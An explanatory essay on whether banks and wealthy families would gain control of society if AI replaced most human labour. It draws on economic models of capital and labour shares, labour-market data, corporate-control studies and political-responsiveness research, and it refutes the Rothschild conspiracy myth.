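# Whether wealthy financial families and banks would keep control of society if advanced AI replaced much human labour

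## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Most working-age adults live on wages, while far fewer live on income from what they own, such as shares, loans, land and buildings. If AI systems did most of the work people now do, employers would have less reason to pay wages, and more of the economy's income would go to whoever owned the computers, the software, the robots and the land they stand on. Rich families, banks and investment funds hold a large part of the world's financial wealth. The question is whether they could use that wealth to gain and keep control of AI-driven production and, through it, of society.

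The argument that AI could break with earlier technology depends on which input to production is scarce. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, divides economic history by that input. Before industry, it was land. With technology A, land T and labour L, output was Y = A F(T, L), and the population grew until an extra worker produced only enough to survive on. In the industrial age, machines (K) replaced land in the equation, giving Y = A F(K, L). Factories can be added much faster than the population grows, so labour became the scarce input, and wages in advanced countries rose roughly twenty-fold along with output. For an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), Korinek writes Y = A F(K, L + M), where M is AI computing power and robots. The plus sign means that a unit of machine work can replace a unit of human work, so no employer would pay a person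 more than the machine costs, and producers can keep building machines. The model is deliberately simple, and it assumes both AGI and robots that can do any physical job.

People who accept this much still disagree about who would gain most. The blogger L Rudolf L argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (December 2024) that labour-replacing AI weakens society's incentives to care about people and makes existing powers more effective and more entrenched. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel make the starker forecast that full automation will probably bring ever-increasing inequality, to the benefit of the heirs of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors.

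The opposing side doubts that ownership would survive the change in a useful form. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (February 2026), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit lists property rights among the assumptions that economists should examine before applying them to a world with AGI. He also suggests that the law might have to protect human minds from some kinds of interference, and asks readers to imagine someone doing macroeconomics for a population of ten-year-olds. The comparison is relevant to ownership too, since a ten-year-old can inherit a fortune but someone else manages it.

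*How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes a position between these. It argues that capital will likely matter more after AGI, but that the people who hold it now may still lose it. Revolutionaries took the French nobles' property by force. The writer worries more that a few nobles would make the laws and the kingdom's finances so intricate that the other nobles would lose their property legally. Cheap labour could also shift value to whatever still limits production, such as sites with large power connections, and the owners of those may not be the people who own today's stocks. Both camps can therefore agree that capital would earn more and still disagree about whether owners would keep it, and which ones.

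### Terms

AGI means AI that can do essentially all the work people do. Korinek's definition covers only intellectual tasks, and he adds capable robots as a separate assumption. The difference matters because plumbers would still have paid work if AGI existed but robots were clumsy.

Capital is everything productive besides labour that somebody can own. Trammell and Patel give the example of the chair and scissors in a barber's shop, and a data centre and the software that runs in it are also capital. Money is a claim that can buy capital, but someone with a great deal of money may find that the capital worth having is not for sale. Many readers took L Rudolf L's "capital" to mean only money, so he added a note to correct them.

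The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the rest, which goes to owners. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a podcast with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, the speakers put the labour share at about 60% and find it surprising that so much automation since the Industrial Revolution has not pushed it lower. AGI might lower it. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) warn that the capital share could rise greatly even if many well-paid jobs survive.

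Owning part of a company usually brings both cash-flow rights, which entitle the holder to a part of the profits, and control rights, which let the holder decide what the company does. The two can be separated. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder holds 20 shares with ten votes each, an heir holds 50 ordinary shares with one vote each, and a fund holds the other 30, also with one vote each, on behalf of ordinary savers. The heir is the largest shareholder and receives half of all profits, but he has only 50 of the 280 votes, about 18%. The founder has 200 votes, so she wins every ballot that a simple majority settles. Lawyers call her arrangement dual-class shares.

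### The people behind the phrase

The phrase "wealthy financial families and banks" covers people in quite different positions. Heirs to old fortunes are often like the heir in the example. They hold claims on many companies but may run none.

Bank shareholders and executives can have influence many times greater than their wealth, because a bank mostly lends other people's money. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans, funded by $92 from depositors and other lenders and $8 from shareholders. A family that owns $5 of the $8 can outvote the other shareholders, choose the executives and so steer all $100 of lending. But because shareholders supply so little of the money, a small loss can wipe them out. If borrowers fail to repay $8, the shareholders have nothing left, and the bank still owes $92 to its depositors and other lenders.

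Asset managers such as BlackRock invest their clients' money and usually vote the shares it buys. In the example above, the manager of the savers' fund casts 30 votes and collects a fee, but has no claim on the profits. Those votes give the manager real power, but only for as long as clients keep their money in the fund.

Founders of technology companies may have both kinds of right in the same firm. They are often far richer than any banker, but they do not belong to the financial elite if that term means people whose power rests on owning or running financial wealth, because their power comes from running the company. A forecast that owners of capital will rule therefore does not imply that bankers will. In Trammell and Patel's forecast, one of the boldest, the winners are the descendants of AI investors. A banking dynasty that keeps its money in government bonds and office buildings would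 not be among them unless it also invested in AI.

### Staying rich, keeping a share, being in control

Arguments about the elite's future also confuse staying rich with keeping a share of the world's wealth and with keeping power. If a family's fortune triples over thirty years while the world's total wealth grows tenfold, the family is richer than before, but its share of the total has fallen by 70%. It can still buy a yacht, but it has lost most of its ability to outbid others for land, chips or political influence.

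Control, as distinct from wealth, is the ability to decide what AI companies build, which laws pass and whom the police obey. A family could keep its full share of the economy as a passive shareholder and have no say in these decisions. An executive or a head of government could have a great deal of say with only modest wealth.

Writers often use evidence for one outcome to support claims about another. Trammell and Patel, following the economist Thomas Piketty, point out that the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, partly because large funds can hire better managers. That argument is about shares of wealth, but Patel's summary of the essay describes the investors' descendants as "controlling all the galaxies". This conclusion also requires the assumption that owners decide what their property does.

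### How much labour AI has replaced so far

The question supposes that AI does most of the work people now do, which has not happened. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026), and revisions removed another 78,000 from the count for the previous two months. Unemployment still fell to 4%, the lowest rate since January 2025, because fewer people are competing for work as immigration falls and baby boomers retire. Some economists think the country now needs almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Employers added about 70,000 jobs a month over 2026, against 9,700 in 2025 and 166,000 in 2023 and 2024. A low unemployment rate can hide people who have given up looking for work, and 178,000 people left the workforce in November. But ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy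 loses 6,000 jobs* (2026) reports that the number who have stopped looking because they believe no jobs exist also fell, to 328,000. For now, the boom in AI investment is also lifting hiring in factories and construction.

The economist Luis Garicano, in *Take the 'messy' job. It will pay off*, recalls that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could push US unemployment as high as 20% within five years. Garicano sees no sign of this. Today's 4% rate counts against the forecast but doesn't refute it, because the forecast runs until 2030. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that the bank Goldman Sachs regards the wave of layoffs as delayed and expects another year in which firms neither hire nor fire much. Berger (2026), a labour-market specialist who says he is no expert on AI, writes in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the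 Labor Market, as of October 2026* that he is "reasonably confident" AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, though he expects unpleasant disruption over "years and probably decades".

The clearest sign of AI replacing workers is among the young. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, up to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. They found no widespread displacement across all ages. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs is therefore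 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers, compared with 15% a year earlier. The declines came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, and are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to take over tasks outright.

It is still unclear how much of this is due to AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* raises a rival explanation: job postings began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT, as interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that the gap persists when they control for exposure to interest rates, and that it kept widening long after rates had peaked. That answers the interest-rate explanation reasonably well, but they have a weaker answer on education. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), acknowledges that the gap shrinks once they account for education, that some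 of the divergence predates generative AI, and that national surveys show a smaller effect than their payroll sample. They call the results descriptive, not causal. A separate analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, reported in EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), found no clear link between AI use and employment as of October.

A dashboard that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updated on 21 October 2026 shows the decline among young workers deepening, with faint signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34. But 22-to-25-year-olds made up only 7.4% of employment in that sample to begin with.

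Interviews suggest why employment totals might show little change for a while. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes 66 interviews that Anthropic's economists held at 58 US firms. Only two firms had abolished a job outright and let someone go because of automation, but two-thirds said they hire fewer people than they would without AI. Nine had cut outside contractors, and one financial company had dropped well over a hundred data processors and developers abroad, who would not appear in US payroll figures. All 58 firms are Anthropic's customers and were not chosen at random, so the proportions mean little beyond this group. Still, it is plausible that firms reduce hiring and contracting rather than dismiss staff, and this fits the Stanford finding on hiring. These cuts are still a long way from an economy that can do without its workers,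 and both mass replacement and any ruling class that would follow from it remain hypotheses.

### How experts rank the danger

Specialists nonetheless take the concentration of power seriously. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 participants rated the severity of 24 risks, each rating only those within their expertise. Power centralisation came fourth, at 3.47 on a scale of 1 to 5, but the top three all scored 3.49, so its exact rank means little. The experts estimated an 18% chance (confidence interval 12% to 25%) that power centralisation would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths,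 more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy.

The estimate fell to 11% with pragmatic countermeasures. The estimate for racing between AI developers started at about the same level, 17%, but fell to 7%. The experts may therefore consider concentrated power harder to undo, although Saeri and colleagues caution that their design cannot separate how tractable a risk is from how high its estimate started. Power centralisation was among the three greatest worries of 23.5% of all participants, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

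These are averages of opinion, and the risk is defined broadly. The definition covers any group that gathers power and resources through AI, "especially those with access to or ownership of powerful AI systems", and includes the unfair distribution of benefits. A government, a cloud company and a founder whose shares carry ten votes each would all fit it, and it does not single out banks or families with long-established wealth. The experts named finance among the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks, and judged the companies that supply computing power and data to be the least vulnerable of the groups they rated. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues state that it did not influence the results.

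## How much control banks and financial families have today

A bank's most direct power is over people who need its money, since it has no police and cannot pass laws. If a company has no savings and every lender refuses to fund its new factory, the factory doesn't get built. One bank's refusal matters much less, because the company can try another bank, the bond market or a private credit fund (an investment fund that makes loans). A company with large profits can pay for the factory itself.

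Lenders have more say over a company once they have lent to it. Loan contracts often contain covenants, which are conditions the borrower must meet until it has repaid the loan. Suppose a company earns $50 million a year, owes $180 million and has a covenant to keep its debt below four times its earnings. Its debt is 3.6 times its earnings, which is within the limit. If earnings fall to $40 million, the ratio rises to 4.5 and the company breaks the covenant, even if it has never missed a payment. The lender may then demand all its money back. More often it agrees to wait, in exchange for higher interest, a halt to dividends or the sale of a division.

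A loan covenant mostly gives a bank a veto. The bank can use it to stop a company from borrowing more or selling its best assets, but not to make the company's engineers design a particular product. The bank's threat to push the company into bankruptcy also weakens as the debt grows, because the bank may lose much of the loan.

### Who votes the shares

Shareholders can choose a company's directors, which lenders normally cannot do. Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, made the best-known attempt to measure this power worldwide. They took 43,060 transnational companies from a 2007 database and traced the chains of shareholdings leading to and from them, which produced a network of about 600,000 owners and companies joined by a million ownership ties. They then calculated how much company revenue each shareholder could influence.

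Their main rule gives a majority shareholder full control of a company. Suppose a family owns 60% of company B, B owns 60% of company C, and B and C each have revenue of $1 billion. As an owner, the family has a claim on $600 million of B's revenue and $360 million of C's (60% of 60%), or $960 million in all. But it controls the full $2 billion, because it decides how B votes its shares in C. In symbols, the control of shareholder i is

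c_i = Σ_j C_ij v_j + Σ_j C_ij c_j

where v_j is the revenue of company j and C_ij is the degree of control that i has over j. The first sum counts the companies that i holds directly, and the second adds whatever those companies control in turn.

The formula overstates control when companies own shares in one another, because it counts the same revenue repeatedly. In an example with six companies worth 1 each, it gives one company control over a total value of 54. Vitali and colleagues devised a correction that reduces this to less than 4.

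After the correction, they found that 737 shareholders held 80% of the control over all the companies' revenue. Under two other rules for turning shares into control, the number of shareholders was 763 and 648. The network also had a core of 1,318 companies that all owned parts of one another, directly or through other companies. Within that core, 147 companies held nearly 40% of the total control, and about three-quarters of these 147 were financial firms.

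Vitali and colleagues called this group a "super-entity". The name suggests that its members act together, but they also wrote that no study had established whether the group had ever acted as a bloc.

A more serious objection is that the study counts shares held for clients as control. Its top fifty includes the asset managers Capital Group, State Street and Vanguard. It also includes the Depository Trust Company, which keeps securities on behalf of banks and brokers and has almost no say over them. Lehman Brothers ranked 34th in the 2007 data but went bankrupt the following year, despite any influence it had over other companies.

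Vitali and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They reply that institutional investors do exert some control, for instance by privately offering management their votes in return for business, and that their measure shows what a shareholder could influence. This defence is reasonable for fund managers, who do vote, but poor for a depository. The study is therefore good evidence that potential influence is concentrated, but provides very little evidence about how anyone uses it.

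The evidence on use is better for the three largest managers of index funds, which buy shares in every company in a market index instead of picking companies. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are the top shareholders in more than 75% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Say on Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* (2026). It puts their combined holding at 15–16% of the index and says this understates their voting influence. Semafor's *Shareholder democracy enters its Disney-princess-BuzzFeed-quiz era* gives a higher figure, around 20% of the average S&P 500 company. Because some shareholders don't vote, a manager's share of the votes exceeds its share of the stock. If the owners of a quarter of the shares did not vote, a 20% holding would carry nearly 27% of the votes.

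That is enough to decide many close contests. Under their 2026 policies, the three companies may vote against directors who fall short of their expectations, according to *A Guide to the Big Three's Proxy Voting Policies* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). In practice, they mostly support whoever already runs the company. When activist investors put up their own candidates for company boards, Vanguard backed 8.6% of those candidates, State Street 11% and BlackRock 14%, according to *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* (Goswami, 2025).

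The three index managers do not lead the rest of the industry either. Morningstar compared the ten largest US managers with the next forty and found "the opposite of coordinated activity". The ten sided with management more often than the market average, and the forty less often. Across the market, average support for shareholder resolutions on environmental and social matters fell from 18.8% in 2023 to 11.6% in 2025, according to *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). The law firm Weil notes in *Updated for 2026 Proxy Season* that all three index managers have now removed references to board diversity from their voting policies. Conservatives had accused them of running a left-wing conspiracy in corporate boardrooms. Political pressure may not fully explain the change, but the change is hard to reconcile with the idea that these firms dictate to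 everyone else.

Bebchuk and Hirst (2022), two legal scholars, are less reassured. They argue that the three managers play down their power, and that their deference to corporate executives insulates those executives from shareholders. On this view, executives gain because the only investors large enough to remove them seldom try. Clients could take the votes back, but few do. Semafor reports that 10 million Vanguard investors could choose how their shares voted in 2024, and 82,000 did so, less than 1%. The managers therefore keep nearly all of these votes. No banking dynasty owns any of the three managers, and Vanguard has no outside shareholders because its own funds own it.

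### What investors can do to governments

Governments borrow by selling bonds, which promise fixed payments. Suppose a bond costs £100 and pays £3 a year, a return of 3%. If investors sell and the price drops to £75, the same £3 gives a new buyer a return of 4%, leaving aside the final repayment. Nobody will then lend to the government for less than 4%. Investors who sell bonds therefore make the government's next loan more expensive, although the government pays no more on the bonds it has already issued.

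In Britain, for example, the finance minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year on 23 September 2022, with no independent forecast and no plan to pay for them. Investors sold government bonds, and within days the return on thirty-year bonds had risen by more than a percentage point. Many pension funds had borrowed to buy more of these bonds. As prices fell, their lenders demanded more security, so the funds sold bonds to raise cash, which drove prices down further. On 28 September the Bank of England, the country's central bank, began buying bonds, eventually spending about £19 billion. Kwarteng lost his job on 14 October. His successor cancelled most of the tax cuts three days later, and on 20 October the prime minister, Liz Truss, announced that she would resign.

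So investors can wreck a budget, and help to bring down a prime minister, in under a month. But this doesn't show that a financial elite was giving the orders. The pension funds sold because they needed cash, and one measure the government dropped, abolishing the top rate of income tax, would have saved bankers a lot of money. The panic also eased when the Bank of England intervened, a public institution that can create the currency Britain borrows in. Greece borrowed in euros, so it had no such institution of its own in its debt crisis after 2009, and its creditors could demand much more.

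Investors can also influence governments without selling anything. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in any market economy. Private companies decide whether to build, hire and expand. If they choose not to, the government loses tax revenue and usually the next election. It cannot order them to invest, so it has to offer them conditions they like.

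The sociologist Fred Block made a related argument in the same year, in his essay *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. He wrote that officials avoid policies that would damage business confidence because they need a healthy economy for their own purposes. Business owners don't have to conspire or even agree for this to happen, because each of them only has to hold back investments that look unprofitable.

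This may be the most important channel, and it is the hardest to measure, because voting records do not show the laws that ministers were afraid to propose. Block himself thought it was weaker in depressions, when companies have already stopped investing, and in wars, when the government directs much of the economy. He noted that governments passed many of their largest reforms in such periods. Threats to leave are also weaker when a business depends on something that cannot move, such as a mine or a port.

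### Whose wishes become policy

Rich people, banks and, more recently, AI companies also spend money on politics directly. This money pays for advertising, lobbyists and access to officials, but it does not buy the votes themselves, and opponents often spend too. One group of political scientists followed 98 issues in the US Congress and found only a modest tendency for the side with more resources to win. Some people also argue that certain donations are closer to extortion, with politicians threatening an industry until it pays. Both points come from the literature review in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014), the most influential paper on the subject.

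"Testing Theories of American Politics" uses 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about whether Americans favoured particular changes in federal policy. For each change, it estimates support among people with a median income and among people at the 90th percentile, who earn more than nine in ten Americans. It also counts the powerful interest groups on each side and records whether the government made the change within four years.

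On their own, the views of median earners predicted policy quite well, with a coefficient of 0.64 (a larger coefficient means a stronger link with what the government did). But when Gilens and Page added the views of the affluent and of interest groups to the same regression, the coefficient for median earners dropped to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. With the other influences held neutral, a proposal had an 18% chance of adoption if one in five affluent people supported it and a 45% chance if four in five did. For median earners, the chance was about 30% however many were in favour.

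This finding does not prove that the United States is an oligarchy, although many journalists said it did. It uses people at the 90th percentile of income to represent the wealthy, and their household income was about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. That is closer to the income of a senior nurse married to a teacher than to that of a banking heir. Gilens and Page defend this choice by citing a survey in which the top 2% of earners agreed much more closely with the top 10% than with the average respondent, but that survey had only 13 policy questions. All three influences together explained just 7.4% of the variation in policy outcomes.

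Their finding that affluent people's preferences had almost no correlation with the positions of business groups (−0.02) bears more directly on whether a single elite is in charge. Affluent people tended to want less government spending on nearly everything, while drug companies lobbied for more spending on health and arms manufacturers for more on weapons.

Critics of Gilens and Page's paper point out that affluent and median Americans mostly want the same things. The correlation between their preferences is 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page correct for survey error. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien examined the same 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6% of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way on 98 (53%) and median earners on 87 (47%), a gap small enough to be chance. Bashir (2015) had already found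 the same 47%, and concluded that Gilens and Page's data do not support their claim that ordinary citizens who disagree with elites "generally lose".

These counts slightly overstate ordinary citizens' influence. Most proposals fail in the American system, so people who oppose a change often win without doing anything. In 67 of their 87 victories, median earners opposed a change that was not adopted. The affluent had a real advantage, though one far short of domination. The government adopted 37% of the changes that the affluent wanted and median earners opposed, compared with 26% of the changes that median earners wanted and the affluent opposed.

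Bashir also challenged the regression itself, using artificial data in which median earners had considerable influence, with a true coefficient of about 0.4. He reported that the method still put the coefficient near zero in more than 20% of trials. Gilens reran the code and found two faults. Bashir had generated about 50,000 datasets and discarded some 95% of them, keeping an unrepresentative remainder, and his way of converting outcomes to yes or no had shrunk the coefficients. Without those two steps, the method went wrong less than 1% of the time. Gilens's reply refutes the simulation result but does not bear on the 185 disagreements.

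Enns argues in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that even where the rich and the middle class support a policy to different degrees, the result is about what one would expect if officials had listened only to the middle class. Elkjær and Klitgaard reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* and found that policy reflects the preferences of the rich better overall, but that results vary considerably between studies. There is therefore good evidence that the rich have an advantage, but not that nobody else has influence.

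These studies provide little evidence about billionaires. Pollsters rarely ask about measures such as a tax break for two or three firms, where a bank's lobbyists might have the most success. Gilens and Page acknowledge that their data, which end in 2002, contain few such cases. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, argues that wealth in America is now far more concentrated than in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century, and that a handful of billionaires have enormous political influence. He expects this to make AI's effects worse than they would have been in the 1950s. His account of today's politics could be correct even if the critics are right about the 1980s and 1990s.

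### The Rothschilds

The popular claim that a few banking families secretly rule the world isn't based on any of this evidence. It is usually made about the Rothschilds, who did once have extraordinary financial power.

Mayer Amschel Rothschild built a coin and finance business in the Jewish ghetto of Frankfurt in the late eighteenth century. His five sons ran banks in Frankfurt, London, Paris, Vienna and Naples. With trusted relatives in five cities, the family could move gold and news across Europe quickly and sell one government's bonds to investors in several countries. Nathan Rothschild, in London, supplied the gold that paid Wellington's army in the last years of the Napoleonic Wars, and in 1875 the London bank lent the British government £4 million to buy shares in the Suez Canal. For much of the nineteenth century, the family's combined business was probably the largest bank in the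 world.

The Rothschilds then fell behind the new joint-stock banks. They lent mainly their own capital and took their partners from the family, whereas joint-stock banks had thousands of shareholders and collected deposits from the public, which raised more money than any family could match. The Rothschilds also relied on agents in the United States and never founded a full bank there, so they missed much of the growth of what became the world's largest economy. Their Naples bank closed in 1863 and their Frankfurt bank in 1901, and governments later seized the Vienna bank and nationalised the Paris one.

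The Rothschild family is still rich. Its best-known firm, Rothschild & Co, advises companies on mergers and manages money for wealthy clients. The family's holding company led a buyout of the other shareholders in 2023 that valued the firm at about €3.7 billion. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had a market value of more than $800 billion at the end of 2025, roughly two hundred times as much. Forbes put Elon Musk's fortune at about $500 billion in October 2025.

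The Rothschilds also own vineyards, property and a separate Swiss private bank, among other things, divided among branches of the family that do not act together. Outsiders cannot calculate the total exactly, but if it were ten times the value of Rothschild & Co, it would be less than a tenth of Musk's fortune. No Rothschild firm appears in Vitali and colleagues' list of the fifty largest holders of corporate control. The only obvious family investment vehicle on the list, in 15th place, belongs to the Waltons, whose money comes from Walmart.

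The claim that the Rothschilds secretly control governments, wars or central banks is an antisemitic myth. Nathan Rothschild was in London during the Battle of Waterloo, but an early version of the myth, in a French pamphlet of 1846, claimed that he watched the battle, raced back to London ahead of the news and made a fortune on the stock exchange. Nazi filmmakers retold the story in 1940, while the regime was persecuting Jews across occupied Europe. The modern version, that the family owns the world's central banks, is also false. The British state has owned the Bank of England since 1946, and in the United States the president nominates the governors of the Federal Reserve and the Senate confirms them.

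### What this power depends on

Every kind of financial power described here depends on other people's cooperation. If a borrower refuses to repay a loan, the bank needs a court to order payment and officials to enforce the order. Shareholders' votes count because company law requires directors to respect the result. Rulers have sometimes seized bankers' wealth instead of repaying them, and the loan contracts gave the bankers little protection.

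Banks also need a state that can pay its debts. They hold large amounts of government bonds, whose value depends on the government's ability to tax, and in a panic they need a government solvent enough to rescue them with public money. In the autumn of 2008, the US Treasury bought shares in the largest American banks to keep the financial system from collapsing.

Finally, lenders and investors have power over people who need credit and over governments that need jobs for their voters. If AI did most of the work, an investor who threatened to close a data centre with fifty employees would put less pressure on a minister than one who threatened to close a car plant with five thousand, unless the government had come to depend on the data centre's taxes or output. Households without wages would have trouble getting loans, and banks could not influence households without loans by threatening to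 withdraw credit.

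## How replacing labour would move income to owners

Investors have been adding machines for more than two centuries, and wages have risen because most machines need people to run them. Suppose a town has 100 lorry drivers and 80 lorries. Twenty drivers have nothing to drive, so haulage firms can keep pay low, and lorry owners can charge high rates. Those rates attract investors, who buy more lorries. Once the town has 120 lorries, twenty stand idle, and firms have to raise pay to compete for drivers. The lorry owners' combined income may fall, because each new lorry lowers the rate owners can charge for all the others.

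Self-driving lorries end this process because a firm that buys one doesn't need a driver for it, so further purchases no longer push up drivers' pay. People can still get work driving, but only for less than the self-driving equipment costs, and that cost falls as manufacturers improve the equipment. In the past, workers in this position could move to jobs that machines couldn't do. If machines could do every job, their cost would limit pay in all of them.

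### The capital share formula

Whether extra capital raises or lowers the owners' share of income depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of using capital, firms respond by using σ% more capital per worker. When σ is constant, economists write output as

Y = [a K^r + (1 − a) L^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is capital, L is labour and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of capital. (At σ = 1, r is zero and the formula becomes Y = K^a L^(1 − a).) If competition pays each input what its last unit adds to output, then

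capital share = a K^r / [a K^r + (1 − a) L^r]

Dividing this by the labour share gives a simpler expression:

capital share / labour share = [a / (1 − a)] × (K/L)^r

More capital per worker lowers the capital share when σ is below 1 (so r is negative) and raises it when σ is above 1 (so r is positive).

Suppose the capital share starts at 40%, so the ratio of capital share to labour share is 40/60, or 0.67, and capital per worker then grows tenfold. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, so the ratio falls by a factor of ten, to 0.067, and the capital share falls to about 6%. At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, so the ratio is multiplied by the square root of ten, to 2.1, and the capital share rises to about 68%. The table applies the formula to an economy that starts with an output of 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40.

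| Elasticity | Output | Wages | Owners' income | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 156 | 146 | 10 | 6% |
| 1 | 251 | 151 | 100 | 40% |
| 2 | 348 | 112 | 236 | 68% |
| Perfect substitutes | 460 | 60 | 400 | 87% |

At an elasticity of 2, the labour share falls from 60% to 32%, yet total wages rise by 86%. Workers can therefore earn more even as their share of income falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a more detailed model. In its baseline, 10% more AI capital raises real wages but cuts the labour share by about 1%. That baseline gives AI capital about a fifth of all income, which is probably far more than AI earns today.

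The last row is the only one in which wages stay the same however much capital investors add. It corresponds to Korinek's equation for an economy with AGI, which adds human and machine work together. Most of the dispute about AGI and inequality is over whether AI will move the economy from the top of this table towards the bottom.

### Piketty on the past and the future

Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. He thought that as the rich kept adding to their capital, the share of national income going to owners rose. This requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, to be above 1. Piketty put it at 1.3 to 1.6.

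In December 2025, Trammell and Patel argued that he was probably wrong about the past, because capital and labour have mostly needed each other. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies by Knoblach and colleagues, who found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy and put the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.45 to 0.87. Trammell and Patel also cite Oberfield and Raval, who put it at 0.5 to 0.7 for US manufacturing. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have lower capital shares, as an elasticity below 1 would predict.

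Their other evidence is less direct. The capital share in developed countries has stayed between 20% and 40% for most of modern history, which would be a coincidence if capital could easily replace labour. Inventors have also worked mainly on saving labour. If a factory had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could do the same work, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient, so inventors would concentrate on the robots instead. And if machines could replace people, each advance in technology could have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the richest economies has been roughly steady.

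Piketty relied on evidence from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when the stock of capital and the capital share were both low. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, and that the pattern reverses when Matthew Rognlie leaves out housing and corrects for depreciation and prices.

The evidence is strong but not unanimous, since Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) estimated an elasticity of about 1.25 from how labour shares changed across countries as machinery became cheaper. More importantly, all these estimates are for machines that people had to design, operate or repair, so they cannot measure the elasticity for machines that do all of this themselves. Trammell and Patel's forecast that Piketty will be right about the future depends on their assumption that such machines will exist.

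If that assumption holds, the distribution of capital largely determines the distribution of income. Economists often summarise a distribution with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. (They first gave 0.83 for wealth, from a UBS report that is no longer online and that Trammell suspects was mistaken.) About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise towards 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 100%. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

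But people own different mixes of assets. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house doesn't help make chips or run robots. Company shares probably would gain value, and their ownership is much more concentrated. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded shares held by households, the next 9% own 39%, and the bottom half own 1%. That implies a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for share ownership. Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen further, partly because many fast-growing private companies accept only large investors. These forecasts describe incomes before any new taxes or transfers that governments might use to narrow the gap.

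### Wages in an economy that runs on computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if computers could do all valuable work. In his model, the amount of each kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power assigned to the work, and α is the computing power it takes to match one person. He makes two assumptions. AGI makes α finite for every kind of work, including physical work, and computing power keeps growing without limit.

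Restrepo then separates bottleneck work from accessory work. Bottleneck work has to keep expanding for the economy to keep growing, or else it becomes ever more expensive. His examples include energy, logistics and science. The economy can grow indefinitely without more accessory work, which might include the arts, fine dining and, he suggests, academic economics. Computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work, while people may keep some accessory work to themselves. Leaving accessory work aside, output becomes

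Y = A(Q + H)

where H is the computing power it would take to match all human workers, and A is the output that a unit of computing power produces.

As in Korinek's model, the cost of the machine then limits a person's pay. If the computing power to match an hour of a bookkeeper's work costs $12, she earns $12 an hour. If the economy grows tenfold because it has ten times as many computers, she still earns $12. People in accessory jobs earn less than it would cost to replace them, because those jobs already have more workers than they need.

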